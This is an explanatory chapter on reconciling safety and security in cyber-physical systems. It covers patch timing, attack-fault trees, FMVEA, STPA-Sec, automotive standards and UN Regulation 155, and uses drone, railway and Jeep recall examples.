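Security engineers want to patch a flaw soon after they learn of it. Menon and Vidalis explain that on a safety-critical system, engineers must first revalidate the changed code, and that more critical systems require more evidence. Even adding an entry to an allow list, which specifies who or what a system accepts, is a change that requires an impact assessment.

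Both delay and haste carry risks. Suppose a drone maker's patch has a 5 per cent chance of containing a dangerous mistake, and that $t$ days of testing reduce this to $0.05\,e^{-t/10}$. Each day of waiting also brings a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody exploits the original flaw. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, the total risk is about

$$0.05\,e^{-t/10} + 0.001\,t$$

The total risk is lowest, at 2.6 per cent, after 16 days of testing. Releasing the patch untested would carry a risk of 5 per cent, and a 90-day recertification would carry 9 per cent, nearly all of it from attacks. If somebody publishes a method of attack and the daily chance of an attack rises to 1 per cent, the company should release the patch at once. However, nobody knows that daily chance nearly this precisely.

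To gain time, the company might temporarily block the radio messages that reach the flaw. This leaves the flight software unchanged, but engineers still have to assess what else the block affects. The company can also keep the radio software separate and maintain a modular safety case, in which each component has its own argument and evidence that it is safe. Engineers could then patch the radio without recertifying everything else. Menon and Vidalis caution that this works only if the components don't interfere with one another.

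### Authentication and deadlines

Checking that a message is genuine takes time. A flight controller that updates its motors 400 times a second has 2.5 milliseconds for each cycle. Suppose its calculations take 1.8 milliseconds and the check takes 0.3 on average but 1.0 at worst. The total averages 2.1 milliseconds but can reach 2.8, which misses the deadline. Safety engineers plan for the worst case, so they would reject the design.

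Some security measures deliberately make timing less predictable. As Menon and Vidalis explain, an attacker may be able to discover a secret key by measuring how long encryption takes. Adding a random delay hides the encryption time, but also makes it harder to guarantee a maximum time.

A separate processor can often resolve this conflict by checking messages before they reach the control loop, so that the checks never delay the motors. The DATUM monitor, for instance, delayed messages to PX4 by about 6 milliseconds. That is more than two cycles of the motor loop above, but it matters much less for a new waypoint from the ground station.

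The delay added by authentication is a poor reason to leave an emergency stop unprotected. A train at 100 kilometres an hour travels only 28 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of its braking distance. Keys are a more serious problem, because a train whose key has expired, or a visiting locomotive that never received the right one, might ignore a genuine alarm. A mistake in distributing keys could affect every train on a line, so authentication can itself introduce a common-cause failure.

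### A safety check that helped an intruder

In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a correct response to a fault could enable an attack. They built a test bench around a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark, and used virtual machines for its control network. They asked whether an intruder who already had access to the office network could cause the reactor to rupture.

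One study combined a fault tree with an attack graph and an event tree. The attack graph contains the steps open to an intruder. The event tree lists, in order, the safety responses that follow a fault, with a yes or no outcome for each. The study's plant model had 32 faults, each with five or six responses.

All three models use one list of facts about the plant, such as "the workstation is connected". Every attack step, fault or safety response $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$ and makes some facts true and others false. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true now and $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, then $a$ can happen, and the new set is

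$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A planning program then searches for a sequence of such steps that ends in a rupture.

Using the attack graph and fault tree together, the planner found a way to cause a first pressure fault but no way to cause a rupture. When Podder and colleagues added the safety responses, it found a way to cause a rupture too. The procedure for a failed pressure sensor tells operators to inspect the plant's control logic from an engineering workstation that is normally disconnected. Connecting the workstation, which no attack step or fault could have done, gave the intruder access to a computer that could change the control logic. The researchers then reproduced the sequence on the test bench.

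The remedy was to isolate the workstation during the check, which made the sequence fail at the point where the intruder needed to reach the workstation. The planner also found that the modelled plant could recover without the check, and that skipping it kept the workstation out of the intruder's reach. That is not a good reason to skip the check in a real plant, because the check may be how operators discover that somebody has altered the control logic.

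The result shows that a rupture is possible in the model, but not how likely it is. It comes from one simulated plant, and an attack caused the first fault in the worked example, so the example does not show an intruder exploiting an accidental breakdown. The method considers only known vulnerabilities and a fixed network configuration. It also treats each safety response as a yes or no, and limits how many times attacks, faults and responses can follow one another. An ordinary attack graph might have revealed the same path if the analyst had drawn the network with the workstation connected, but analysts may well draw a plant in its normal state and overlook what changes during repairs.

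### Ways of resolving a conflict

Menon and Vidalis recommend defence in depth, which means several overlapping layers of protection. If designers settle a conflict in favour of either safety or security, they add another layer to cover the weakness this leaves in the other. For example, isolating the workstation cuts off the intruder's connection while letting operators keep their safety check.

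Authentication is the obvious extra layer of protection for a stop signal, but designers must decide what a train does when authentication fails. An attacker can exploit a train that obeys unsigned signals, while a train that ignores them could collide because of a faulty key. As a compromise, an unsigned signal could put the train into a degraded mode, in which it slows until the driver can stop within the visible stretch of track and speeds up again once a dispatcher confirms that nothing is wrong. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a train that has slowed from 120 to 30 kilometres an hour needs about a sixteenth of the distance to stop. An attacker could still delay the train, but for less time than if the signal stopped it completely.

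Companies can also limit what a single remote command can do. A robotaxi operator might let one employee stop one car immediately but require two to stop the whole fleet. Waiting for the second approval would delay the stop if a bad update had made every car dangerous, so the first employee could order all the cars to slow down in the meantime. A stop button on the car itself needs no such limit, since each press affects only that car and the person pressing it has to be there.

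Priority rules determine in advance which command prevails. For example, a car's own collision sensor could override a remote order to drive on, and a train that receives a stop signal on a bridge could continue to the far side unless its driver sees an obstruction. The train rule is risky because the danger may be just beyond the bridge and out of sight.

### Should safety always win?

Giving safety priority in every conflict is a simple rule, and the strong argument for it is that a death is irreversible, whereas a company can replace a stolen drone. British law also requires operators to reduce safety risks to as low as reasonably practicable, while Menon and Vidalis describe security as depending more on how much risk an organization is willing to accept.

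Putting safety first works well when the security measure protects only property or information. For example, hospital staff should be able to bypass a password if a patient is dying. Security teams sometimes let an attack continue so that they can study it, but if an intruder is flying a drone over a crowded street, the priority is to land it safely.

A rule that safety comes first gives much less guidance when people's safety is at stake on both sides. For example, accepting stop signals without authentication helps protect passengers from a collision, but requiring authentication helps prevent an attacker from stranding them on a bridge. Menon and Vidalis, whose own approach favours neither safety nor security, cite the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Attackers can also easily anticipate a fixed rule. If an emergency always overrides a lock, they can open the lock by staging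 an emergency.

Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that radio-stop presents a choice between two safety risks, which engineers should compare as they would any others. That comparison depends on how often and where somebody will misuse the signal. Poland's railway kept the old signal in service until its replacement was ready, accepting hundreds of false stops a year to avoid missing a genuine alarm. This is easy to defend if each false stop delays trains by a few minutes, but harder once somebody starts deliberately stopping trains on bridges.

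## Analysing faults and attacks together

To weigh a missed stop signal against a malicious one, engineers need an analysis that includes both. Safety and security specialists usually work with separate tools. A white paper from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, lists fault trees and failure-mode tables for safety and attack trees and threat categories for security, and says it is unclear how the two sets fit together.

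Several families of methods try to analyse faults and attacks together. They differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from an unwanted outcome, a component, a hazard or a command. A delivery drone that comes down over people is a convenient example for comparing them.

### Both causes in one tree

An attack-fault tree has one unwanted event at the top and both breakdowns and attack steps at the bottom. Kumar and Stoelinga (2017) presented the method in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* as a way to find root causes and estimate the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption. Their trees have gates that depend on order, besides the usual AND and OR gates, because an attacker may have to get into a building before doing anything else there. According to Kolb and colleagues, an analyst can also describe the attacker's skills and resources and calculate how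 likely an attack is to succeed within a given budget.

Attack trees and fault trees are easy to join because, without numbers, they are the same thing. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that simple versions of both have the same gates and the same minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event.

Suppose the drone has one radio link to its ground station and lands on the spot if it loses the link. Over a crowded street, it would come down on people. In a simplified tree, the top event has three possible causes: the radio breaks, a motor fails, or somebody jams the link. The jamming branch is an AND gate because it requires both an attempt and a strong enough jammer. The table gives invented probabilities for one flight over such a street. Somebody tries to jam one flight in 10,000, and half of those attempts succeed. The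 backup is a second radio on the same frequency band, and it breaks down independently of the first.

| Branch | One link | With a backup link |
|---|---|---|
| Radio failure | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Motor failure | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Jamming | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Total | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The backup link cuts the risk from faults by 95 per cent but leaves the risk from jamming unchanged, because one jammer drowns out both radios. Overall, the drone becomes a little over four times safer, though a safety team that looked only at faults would report an improvement of about 20 times. Jamming now accounts for 83 per cent of the remaining risk, up from 19 per cent, so a third radio on the same band would help very little.

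Now suppose the backup uses the mobile phone network, on a different frequency. An attacker then needs two jammers, unless one link has already failed. A dead link combined with one jammer appears in neither a pure fault tree nor a pure attack tree. This combination can matter even though it requires two unlikely events on the same flight. The backup lets the drone fly normally with a dead radio, so nobody may notice the fault. If engineers test the radio only every 100 flights, it is already dead at take-off on about 1 per cent of flights. An attacker who jams the phone link on every flight would need about 100 attempts to bring a drone down. Testing both links before every flight takes very little effort and removes most of this risk.

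### Adding the defences

Attack-fault-defense trees also include countermeasures. Their extra gate, called an inhibition gate, blocks an event from spreading upwards while a defence works. If $L$ is the loss of the link, $D$ means that the drone has a defence against it, and $F$ means that this defence fails, then the loss has its effect when

$$L \land (\lnot D \lor F)$$

*Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) explains the gate with a small system that has four minimal cut sets. One defence eliminates three of them. Another eliminates none but enlarges one set from two events to three, because the defence now has to fail too.

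An obvious defence is for the drone to fly home when it loses the link instead of landing on the spot. Losing the link then brings it down over people only if the return also goes wrong, for instance because somebody entered the wrong home point. If that happens on one flight in 1,000, the jamming figure in the table falls from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

However, that calculation assumes the jammer relies on luck. An attacker who knows the drone flies home can also bring a spoofer and send it to the wrong place. If one successful jammer in five does this and the spoofing works, the figure is about $10^{-5}$, the same as for motor failure. Multiplying by 1 in 1,000 would have underestimated it by a factor of 200.

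### Adding up chance and choice

Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently. At an OR gate in a fault tree, the analyst calculates the probability that at least one of the events happens. Budde and colleagues point out that in an attack tree the analyst usually takes the highest probability instead, because an attacker picks the most promising option and doesn't try everything. In their example, the same tree gives 0.455 as a fault tree and 0.35 as an attack tree. A tree produces these figures if the top event requires one event with probability 0.7 and either of two others with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The fault calculation is $0.7 \times 0.65$ and the attack calculation is $0.7 \times 0.5$.

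Times also combine differently for faults and attacks. Two parts of a machine wear out at the same time, but a burglar working alone has to silence the dog and then disable the alarm, so the times for the two steps add up.

A mixed tree therefore needs a rule for each kind of event. One reasonable procedure is to let the attacker choose first and then add the effects of chance. If $P_f$ is the probability of a fault that causes the top event, $q$ is the probability that somebody attacks, and $p_i$ is the probability that attack option $i$ works, then

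$$P(\text{top event}) = 1 - (1 - P_f)\big(1 - q \max_i p_i\big)$$

For the drone with a backup on the same band, $P_f$ is about $10^{-5}$ and $q$ is $10^{-4}$. If the attacker can either jam the link, with a 0.5 chance of success, or break into the ground station, with a 0.3 chance, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. Treating both options as chance events would give $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in $q$, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The formula also assumes that attacks are independent of faults, so it doesn't cover an attacker who waits for a radio to fail.

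Steiner and Liggesmeyer avoid some of this false precision. They keep both causes in one tree but give faults a probability and attacks a rating such as low, medium or high. The combination of a dead radio and a jammer might then have a probability of 1 in 100 and a rating of "high". However, this can leave two risks without a clear order. Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether to deal first with a fault probability of 1 in 100,000 combined with a "medium" attack, or 1 in a million combined with a "high" one.

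### Starting from components

The US Department of Defense developed failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. Engineers divide a system into components and list the ways each can fail. For each failure mode they record the causes, the effect on the whole system, the severity and, if possible, the frequency.

Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues extended this table to attacks in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* and called the result failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). A vulnerability replaces the failure's cause, and a threat mode replaces the failure mode. The analysis also needs a threat agent, somebody who exploits the vulnerability. The threat modes come from a standard list called STRIDE: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying responsibility for an action),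 information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). The table applies the method to the drone's satellite receiver.

| What goes wrong | Kind | Weakness or cause | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position | failure | corroded antenna | switches to other sensors or lands |
| No position | denial of service | faint signal that a jammer can drown out | switches to other sensors or lands |
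| Wrong position | failure | signals reflected by tall buildings | drifts off its route |
| Wrong position | spoofing | receiver can't verify the signal's source | goes where the spoofer sends it |

Listing faults and attacks in the same table makes it harder to overlook an attack that has the same effect as a familiar fault. It also helps engineers see which remedies work against both. A good alternative to satellite navigation helps in all four rows, whereas a better antenna mainly helps in the first.

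Schmittner and colleagues estimate how likely an attack is by adding four ratings, each from 1 to 3, for a total between 4 and 12. Two ratings describe the attacker's motivation and capabilities. The other two describe how reachable the system is and how common its components are. Component type matters because attackers know less about unusual equipment.

Addition is a poor way to combine these ratings. An expert who badly wants to attack an unusual machine with no network connection gets $3+3+1+1 = 8$. A bored amateur facing standard equipment on the public internet also gets $1+1+3+3 = 8$, although the two situations call for very different precautions. The reachability scale also suits office networks better than drones. A satellite receiver has no network connection, so it gets the lowest rating, even though anybody nearby with a transmitter can reach it.

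Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the score against failure probabilities, so an 8 doesn't correspond to any number of failures per hour. They looked for better data in an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, which set up three decoy industrial systems and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. They advise against using such counts in calculations for now. The decoys were on the internet to attract attacks, and a working plant may receive far more or far fewer.

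### Starting from hazards

Security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, or SAHARA, begins with hazards instead of components. It adds the STRIDE threat categories to HARA, the hazard analysis and risk assessment that carmakers use to identify dangerous malfunctions and decide how strict the safety requirements must be. Analysts rate each threat by the resources and know-how an attack would require and by how serious the result would be. Threats that could endanger people then go into the safety analysis alongside malfunctions.

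For the drone, a parcel falling on somebody would be a hazard whether the latch breaks or an intruder sends the command to release the parcel. The safety team can then set one requirement for both causes, such as a latch that cannot open above a certain height.

A risk can also disappear between the two analyses. A security analyst might rate jamming the drone's link as harmless to people because the drone just flies home. The threat would then never reach the safety team, who are most likely to know that the flight home passes over a school.

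### Starting from a command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, rests on the view that accidents result from inadequate control, which doesn't always involve a broken part. Its extension STPA-Sec covers security. The analyst

1. decides which losses are unacceptable
2. identifies the hazards that could lead to them
3. draws the control structure, meaning who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back
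4. identifies commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances
5. works out how each unsafe command could come about.

STPA and STPA-Sec share the first four steps. The analyst considers deliberate actions only in the fifth, and so can decide what has to be prevented without first guessing who might attack.

For the drone, the loss is an injury to somebody on the ground, and the hazard is the drone descending where there are people. The operator sends commands through the ground station to the flight controller, which controls the motors. The feedback includes the drone's position, its battery level and the state of the link. One command, "return to launch", makes the drone fly to a stored home point and land. The operator can give this command, and the flight controller gives it automatically when the link fails.

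A command can be unsafe in four ways. It can be missing when the system needs it, issued when it does harm, badly timed, or last too short or too long a time. The table shows each of these for the "return to launch" command.

| Unsafe control action | Cause without malice | Cause with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No return: the drone loses its link over a festival and hovers until its battery runs out | somebody set the drone to hold position after losing its link | an intruder changed that setting |
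| Harmful return: the drone lands in a crowd | the crew moved the launch site but left the old home point in the software | a spoofer shifts the drone's apparent position |
| Badly timed return: the drone heads home before climbing above the rooftops | somebody set the return height too low | an intruder lowered it during the flight |
| Return stops too soon: the drone lands halfway | the parcel was heavier than the software assumed, so the battery ran down early | repeated jamming made the drone turn back several times and used up its battery |

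An attack and a fault can cause the same harmful return. If a spoofer makes the drone appear 80 metres east of its true position, it lands 80 metres west of the pad. It lands in the same place if nobody interferes but the operator enters a home point 80 metres too far west. In both cases the ground station shows the drone exactly at its home point, so the operator has no reason to intervene.

One requirement covers both causes. Before it descends, the drone must confirm that it is above the pad, using a source that depends on neither the satellite signal nor the stored home point. A camera that recognizes a marker on the pad would meet this requirement. A backup radio link would not help, because this mistake does not involve the radio link.

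The new requirement needs the same analysis. If snow covers the marker, the drone may hover until its battery runs out, which is another case of the missing return. The drone therefore needs an alternative, such as a second landing site or a pilot who can look through the camera and approve the landing.

### What each family misses

The three approaches would all eventually produce "spoofed position" as a cause, but they make different problems easy to find.

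| | Attack-fault trees | FMVEA and SAHARA | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and order | only with special gates | hard to express | a standard question for every command |
| False feedback | only if the analyst adds it as an event | mostly for one component or hazard at a time | central to the analysis |
| Human decisions | usually a single event such as "operator error" | little room for reasons | the operator is part of the control structure |
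| Numbers | probability, cost, time | ratings | none |

An analyst using a table of components is likely to miss accidents in which every component works. For example, a drone can fly to an old home point even though its receiver and motors work and its software follows its instructions. The analyst could add the home point to the table as a component, but only after suspecting that it mattered.

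Trees have a similar weakness. They include only the causes an analyst thinks of, and the analyst can stop at an event such as "operator error" without asking what led to it. In the example above, the operator made no error after take-off. The display showed false information, and the operator reasonably accepted it.

STPA-Sec handles such cases better, but it produces a long list of scenarios without indicating which matter most. Kolb and colleagues note that it is still manual and depends on experts who know the system well. It may uncover conflicts between safety and security, but it isn't designed to document them. A company with money for only three improvements would still need a tree, a rating or an argument to choose among the drone's eight causes.

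Engineers can therefore use the methods in sequence. STPA-Sec suits early design, when they can still change what "return to launch" does and may not have chosen the components. A tree is more useful later, for comparing a second radio with a camera.

### Evidence from satellites and electric cars

Soltani, Diale and colleagues applied an attack-fault-defense tree to a cloud service that Ascentio Technologies in Argentina was developing for satellite operators to send commands and receive data. The tree had 22 minimal cut sets, and the defences in the model eliminated 16 of them. Network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder can't move freely, eliminated ten by itself. Six had no effective defence, including an insider attack, malware and human error, each of which could cause a failure on its own.

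One of the 22 sets combined a stolen username and password with a human error, and adding a second login step eliminated that set. The list also includes human error as a set on its own. If both entries refer to the same error, the longer set isn't minimal, and the second login step achieves nothing because the error alone is enough. They may refer to different errors, since a later version of the tree has four numbered human errors. Readers can't tell from the list, which is a practical problem for a diagram meant to help specialists from different fields understand one another.

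That later version comes from June 2025. Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, developed a language for putting questions to such trees and wrote example questions for the satellite service and for Gridshield. Gridshield is a system that reduces the charging power of electric cars when the local grid is close to overload. One question is whether switching on Gridshield is always enough to prevent an overload. With $R$ for any combination of attacks and faults, $PO$ for the overload and $GO$ for Gridshield, it becomes

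$$\forall_R\,\big(\lnot PO\,[GO \mapsto 1]\big)$$

Another question is whether two human errors are always enough to corrupt a satellite's data, even with every defence switched on. Such questions are more useful to a designer than a long list of cut sets. The study demonstrates how to write these questions but does not report the answers, so it provides little evidence on whether the method improved either system.

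Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues also conclude that the Gridshield tree shows large-scale attacks are unlikely without an insider. The tree has no probabilities, so it can show at most that every large attack it contains requires an insider. It doesn't estimate how often insiders turn against their employers.

### Building the tree automatically

Drawing a large tree by hand takes a long time, and it goes out of date when somebody updates the software. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, describe a set of programs called SAFT-GT that builds much of the tree from a running system. A safety expert first draws a fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. The programs then

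1. record which software components exchange data
2. identify the software libraries those components use
3. search public databases for known vulnerabilities in these libraries
4. turn the vulnerabilities into attack trees and attach them where they fit
5. calculate the mean time until the top event.

In the example, a drone crashes into a person. The drone can lose control because its messages get lost, for instance when a flood of network traffic exploits a flaw in a communication library. Several intermediate steps connect the general event "messages get lost" to a specific flaw in a library, and the researchers wrote these steps by hand as reusable fragments.

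To get a failure rate for an attack, SAFT-GT uses a public score that estimates how likely somebody is to exploit a given vulnerability. If the score is $s$, the calculation assumes that the probability of exploitation reaches $s$ after 30 days:

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-s)}{30 \text{ days}}$$

A score of 0.1 gives a mean time of about 285 days. But the score concerns exploitation "in the wild", on any system. Criminals may use a flaw daily against office computers but never against a particular drone, and a saboteur may attack that drone through a flaw with a very low score. Pekaric and colleagues accept that the result is not an absolute prediction and recommend using it only to compare versions of the same system. They also write that a falling mean time indicates a more secure state, but it must indicate a less secure one, since the drone would fail sooner.

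In the laboratory, the programs found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and built a tree with 1,845 nodes. Part of the tree's size came from a text search that probably attached some vulnerabilities wrongly. A complete run took about 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent identifying libraries and searching for vulnerabilities. That is fast enough for a check after every software update, but too slow for SAFT-GT's more ambitious purpose of helping a drone reconfigure itself in flight, unless most of the results are computed beforehand.

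Seven experts, all from research, attended a two-hour workshop about SAFT-GT. Six considered the approach relevant or very relevant. One considered it applicable and six were neutral, which is understandable because they had watched presentations but had not used the programs. One expert was sceptical about relying on the calculated figures, because many successful attacks never enter the public records. The databases also list flaws in software, so somebody would probably have to manually add jamming and spoofing, the attacks that mattered most in the delivery drone's tree.

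### How well tested the methods are

Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 formal methods for analysing safety and security together. Half of them combined fault trees with attack trees. None introduced a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other, or a new measure for the trade-off between them. The survey found no large case study of any of the methods, and the examples for attack-fault trees had at most 24 gates.

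The survey modelled the same locked door in each method where possible, which helps readers compare what the notations can express but doesn't show which method helps people find more problems. In a controlled comparison, several teams, each trained in a different method, would analyse the same system, and researchers would count the hazards each team missed. Neither the survey nor the satellite, Gridshield or SAFT-GT studies included such a comparison. STPA's developers report that it has found the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, but their comparisons covered only safety.

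Evidence of industrial use is also limited. A guide from the German car industry's association (VDA, 2025) describes HARA, STPA and threat analysis as separate methods. This suggests that carmakers approach joint analysis by combining existing methods, though a list of methods can't show how engineers use them.

### Should the analyses stay separate?

There are good reasons to keep the safety and security analyses separate but coordinated. Specialists know their own methods, and few people are expert in both fields. Even the participants in the SAFT-GT workshop had more experience in safety than in security. Schmittner and colleagues observe that security measures need updating much more often than safety measures, because attackers' methods and knowledge change. If every new vulnerability reopened the whole safety analysis, the safety team would have to keep repeating its work. Separate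 analyses also avoid combining judgements about an attacker's intentions with failure rates for parts such as motors.

Safety and security specialists can coordinate through a shared model of the system. In some of the methods that Kolb and colleagues surveyed, each group checks its own requirements against that model. In the locked-door example, a rule that lets everybody escape a fire makes the check against burglars fail, so the specialists discover the conflict without merging their methods.

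Leveson (2020), who helped to develop STPA-Sec, argues for the opposite approach, with a single definition that includes both safety and security and new analysis methods based on it. In her view, security specialists should look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. Separate teams can otherwise look only for the problems in their own field. A safety team may assume that nobody is jamming the phone link, while a security team assumes that the radio works, so neither examines the drone with one dead link and one jammed one. Podder and colleagues' chemical plant, where a safety check gave an intruder access, is a similar case.

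The argument for a joint analysis is strongest at the beginning, because the safety and security teams need to work from the same list of unacceptable losses and the same control structure. They can agree on both without sharing numerical estimates. After that, specialists can investigate breakdowns and attacks separately and update their work at their own pace. The teams should meet again to review any remedy for faults that an attacker could target, such as a backup link, a repair procedure or an automatic return to launch.

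## Safety and security rules for road vehicles and drones

Laws and industry standards determine which of these analyses a company must carry out. Most rules cover either faults or attacks and leave the company to connect the two. The main safety standard for cars is ISO 26262. Its security counterpart, ISO/SAE 21434, rates dangers differently.

### One event, two ratings

Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. Because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, its analysts would assume that a part or program has failed. They would then rate three things:

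- **Severity**, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure**, from E1 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10 per cent of driving time.
- **Controllability**, from C1 to C3, for how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90 per cent could.

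A high-speed collision from behind can kill, many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on motorways, and the driver behind has very little time to react. The ratings are therefore S3, E4 and C3. A table in the standard converts them into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The table follows a simple pattern in which a sum of 7 gives A and a sum of 10 gives D:

$$S + E + C = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ASIL D}$$

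Another analyst might argue that the braking is dangerous only when somebody is following closely, choose E3, and get ASIL C. At ASIL D, the usual target for random hardware failures that could cause the braking is fewer than one per $10^8$ hours. For design faults, the standard requires stricter working methods instead of a target rate.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts assume that an attacker makes the car brake, then rate the impact on safety, money, privacy and the car's operation as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety classes come from ISO 26262, so a possible death counts as severe. The analysts then rate the attack's feasibility from very low to high. Rating feasibility, like using the effort measure that Littlewood and colleagues proposed, avoids the dispute over attack probabilities.

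One of the standard's methods scores an attack by adding points for five kinds of difficulty. The table applies the method's example scores to an attack over the mobile phone network, before and after someone publishes a way to carry it out.

| What the attack takes | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to six months: 17 | up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
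| Knowledge of the car | restricted: 3 | public: 0 |
| Opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | specialized: 4 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 30 | 4 |
| Feasibility | very low | high |
| Risk value, from 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 |

The car, the braking and the ASIL are the same in both columns. An ASIL specifies how carefully engineers must work to prevent a malfunction, and they assign it before adding any safeguards. The risk value measures how serious a threat is given how hard the attack currently is, which depends on the car's defences and the attacker's tools. Seeing "ASIL D" beside "risk 2" is therefore not a reason to conclude that the malfunction matters far more than the attack.

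Exposure also makes the ASIL hard to compare with the security impact rating. If the car brakes without reason only on icy bridges, the exposure might fall to E1 and the ASIL to A. The impact rating stays severe because an attacker can wait until the car is on an icy bridge.

Adding the two results would be worse. If a company counted ASIL D as 4 and added the risk value of 2, the total would be 6. A second hazard with ASIL B and a risk value of 5 would get 7 and appear more urgent. Yet the first hazard still needs the strictest protection against malfunctions, even though it is difficult to cause through an attack. The two teams can share the severity rating and the goal that the car must not brake hard without reason, but they need to keep the results separate.

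### Where the two teams must talk

ISO 26262 requires a company to maintain effective communication between its functional safety and cybersecurity specialists, and ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement. An annex to ISO 26262 suggests what they might exchange. The safety team can share its list of hazards, which helps the security team recognize which threats are dangerous. The security team can describe its planned protections so that the safety team can check, for example, whether authentication would delay a braking command.

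The annex is guidance, and neither standard provides a joint rating or a rule for settling conflicts between safety and security. A company could meet the requirement by holding a monthly meeting that achieves very little. Since ISO 21448 separately covers functional insufficiencies, a carmaker may need three analyses of the same unwanted braking.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current while a new edition is being prepared. In January 2024, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027. ISO (2026) lists the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, at stage 40.20 on 14 October 2026, meaning that national standards bodies had begun voting on it.

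### What UN Regulation 155 requires

ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union and Japan require new cars to comply with a UN regulation on cybersecurity. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), before a manufacturer can sell a type of car, it needs a certificate for its system of managing cyber risks, valid for at most three years, and approval of the car itself. To get that approval, the manufacturer must assess the car's risks exhaustively, add proportionate protections and test whether they work. The approval authority also tests a car, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high.

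After the sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring cars on the road for attacks and vulnerabilities, respond within a "reasonable timeframe", and be able to supply data for investigating an attack. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so it leaves open how to balance a fast patch against careful testing.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. They include an attack that stops the servers a car relies on, false satellite-navigation messages, and falsified settings for the brakes or airbags. Some can occur without malice, such as software bugs and accidental loss of cloud data. The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, without mentioning intent.

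Manufacturers may treat such a list as a checklist. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop on vehicle cybersecurity concluded that the regulation works mainly through the risk assessment and that the annex should not be used this way. *UN R155 compliance*, by VicOne, a company that sells car security services, states that the certificate shows that a manufacturer had certain processes at the time of an audit, but not that its cars can withstand later attacks.

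The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation also requires approval authorities to employ people who understand risk assessment for cars, and it gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples. An inspector with that background is in a good position to notice when a security measure creates a hazard.

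### The Jeep recall

The United States does not apply Regulation 155. Its regulators can instead treat a vulnerability as a safety defect, as they did in 2015. That July, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway.

The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler's US company, had known about the weakness for a year and a half. According to the chronology that FCA US (2015) submitted to NHTSA, an outside firm's penetration test found it in January 2014. The radio had a communications port, unintentionally left open, that accepted commands without checking who sent them. The radio's firewall also let in outside devices by default. In the 2004 taxonomy, the open port was both a non-malicious development fault and a vulnerability. Regulation 155 now lists unnecessary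 open ports as a threat.

FCA US closed the port on new cars from July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015 for an update. The company planned to offer the update through a service bulletin and letters to customers. On 21 July, NHTSA asked for a safety recall instead.

FCA US agreed to the recall but did not accept that there was a defect. It knew of no accident, injury or unauthorized access outside research. By 23 July, the mobile network had blocked the port nationwide, which removed the known long-range risk. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) adds that the attack required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to one of the cars and a long time to write the code. According to the same filing, the remaining risk came from short-range wireless connections (about 30 metres) and affected only the roughly 3 per cent of owners who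 subscribed to a mobile hotspot.

These arguments reasonably support a low feasibility rating, but they describe the effort of developing the attack for the first time. An attacker who had finished the code could have used it on other cars without touching them. The absence of incidents is also weak evidence about an attack that nobody outside research had yet developed. When NHTSA opened a review of the recall, it had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file, and one entry under "other" for the researchers' demonstration.

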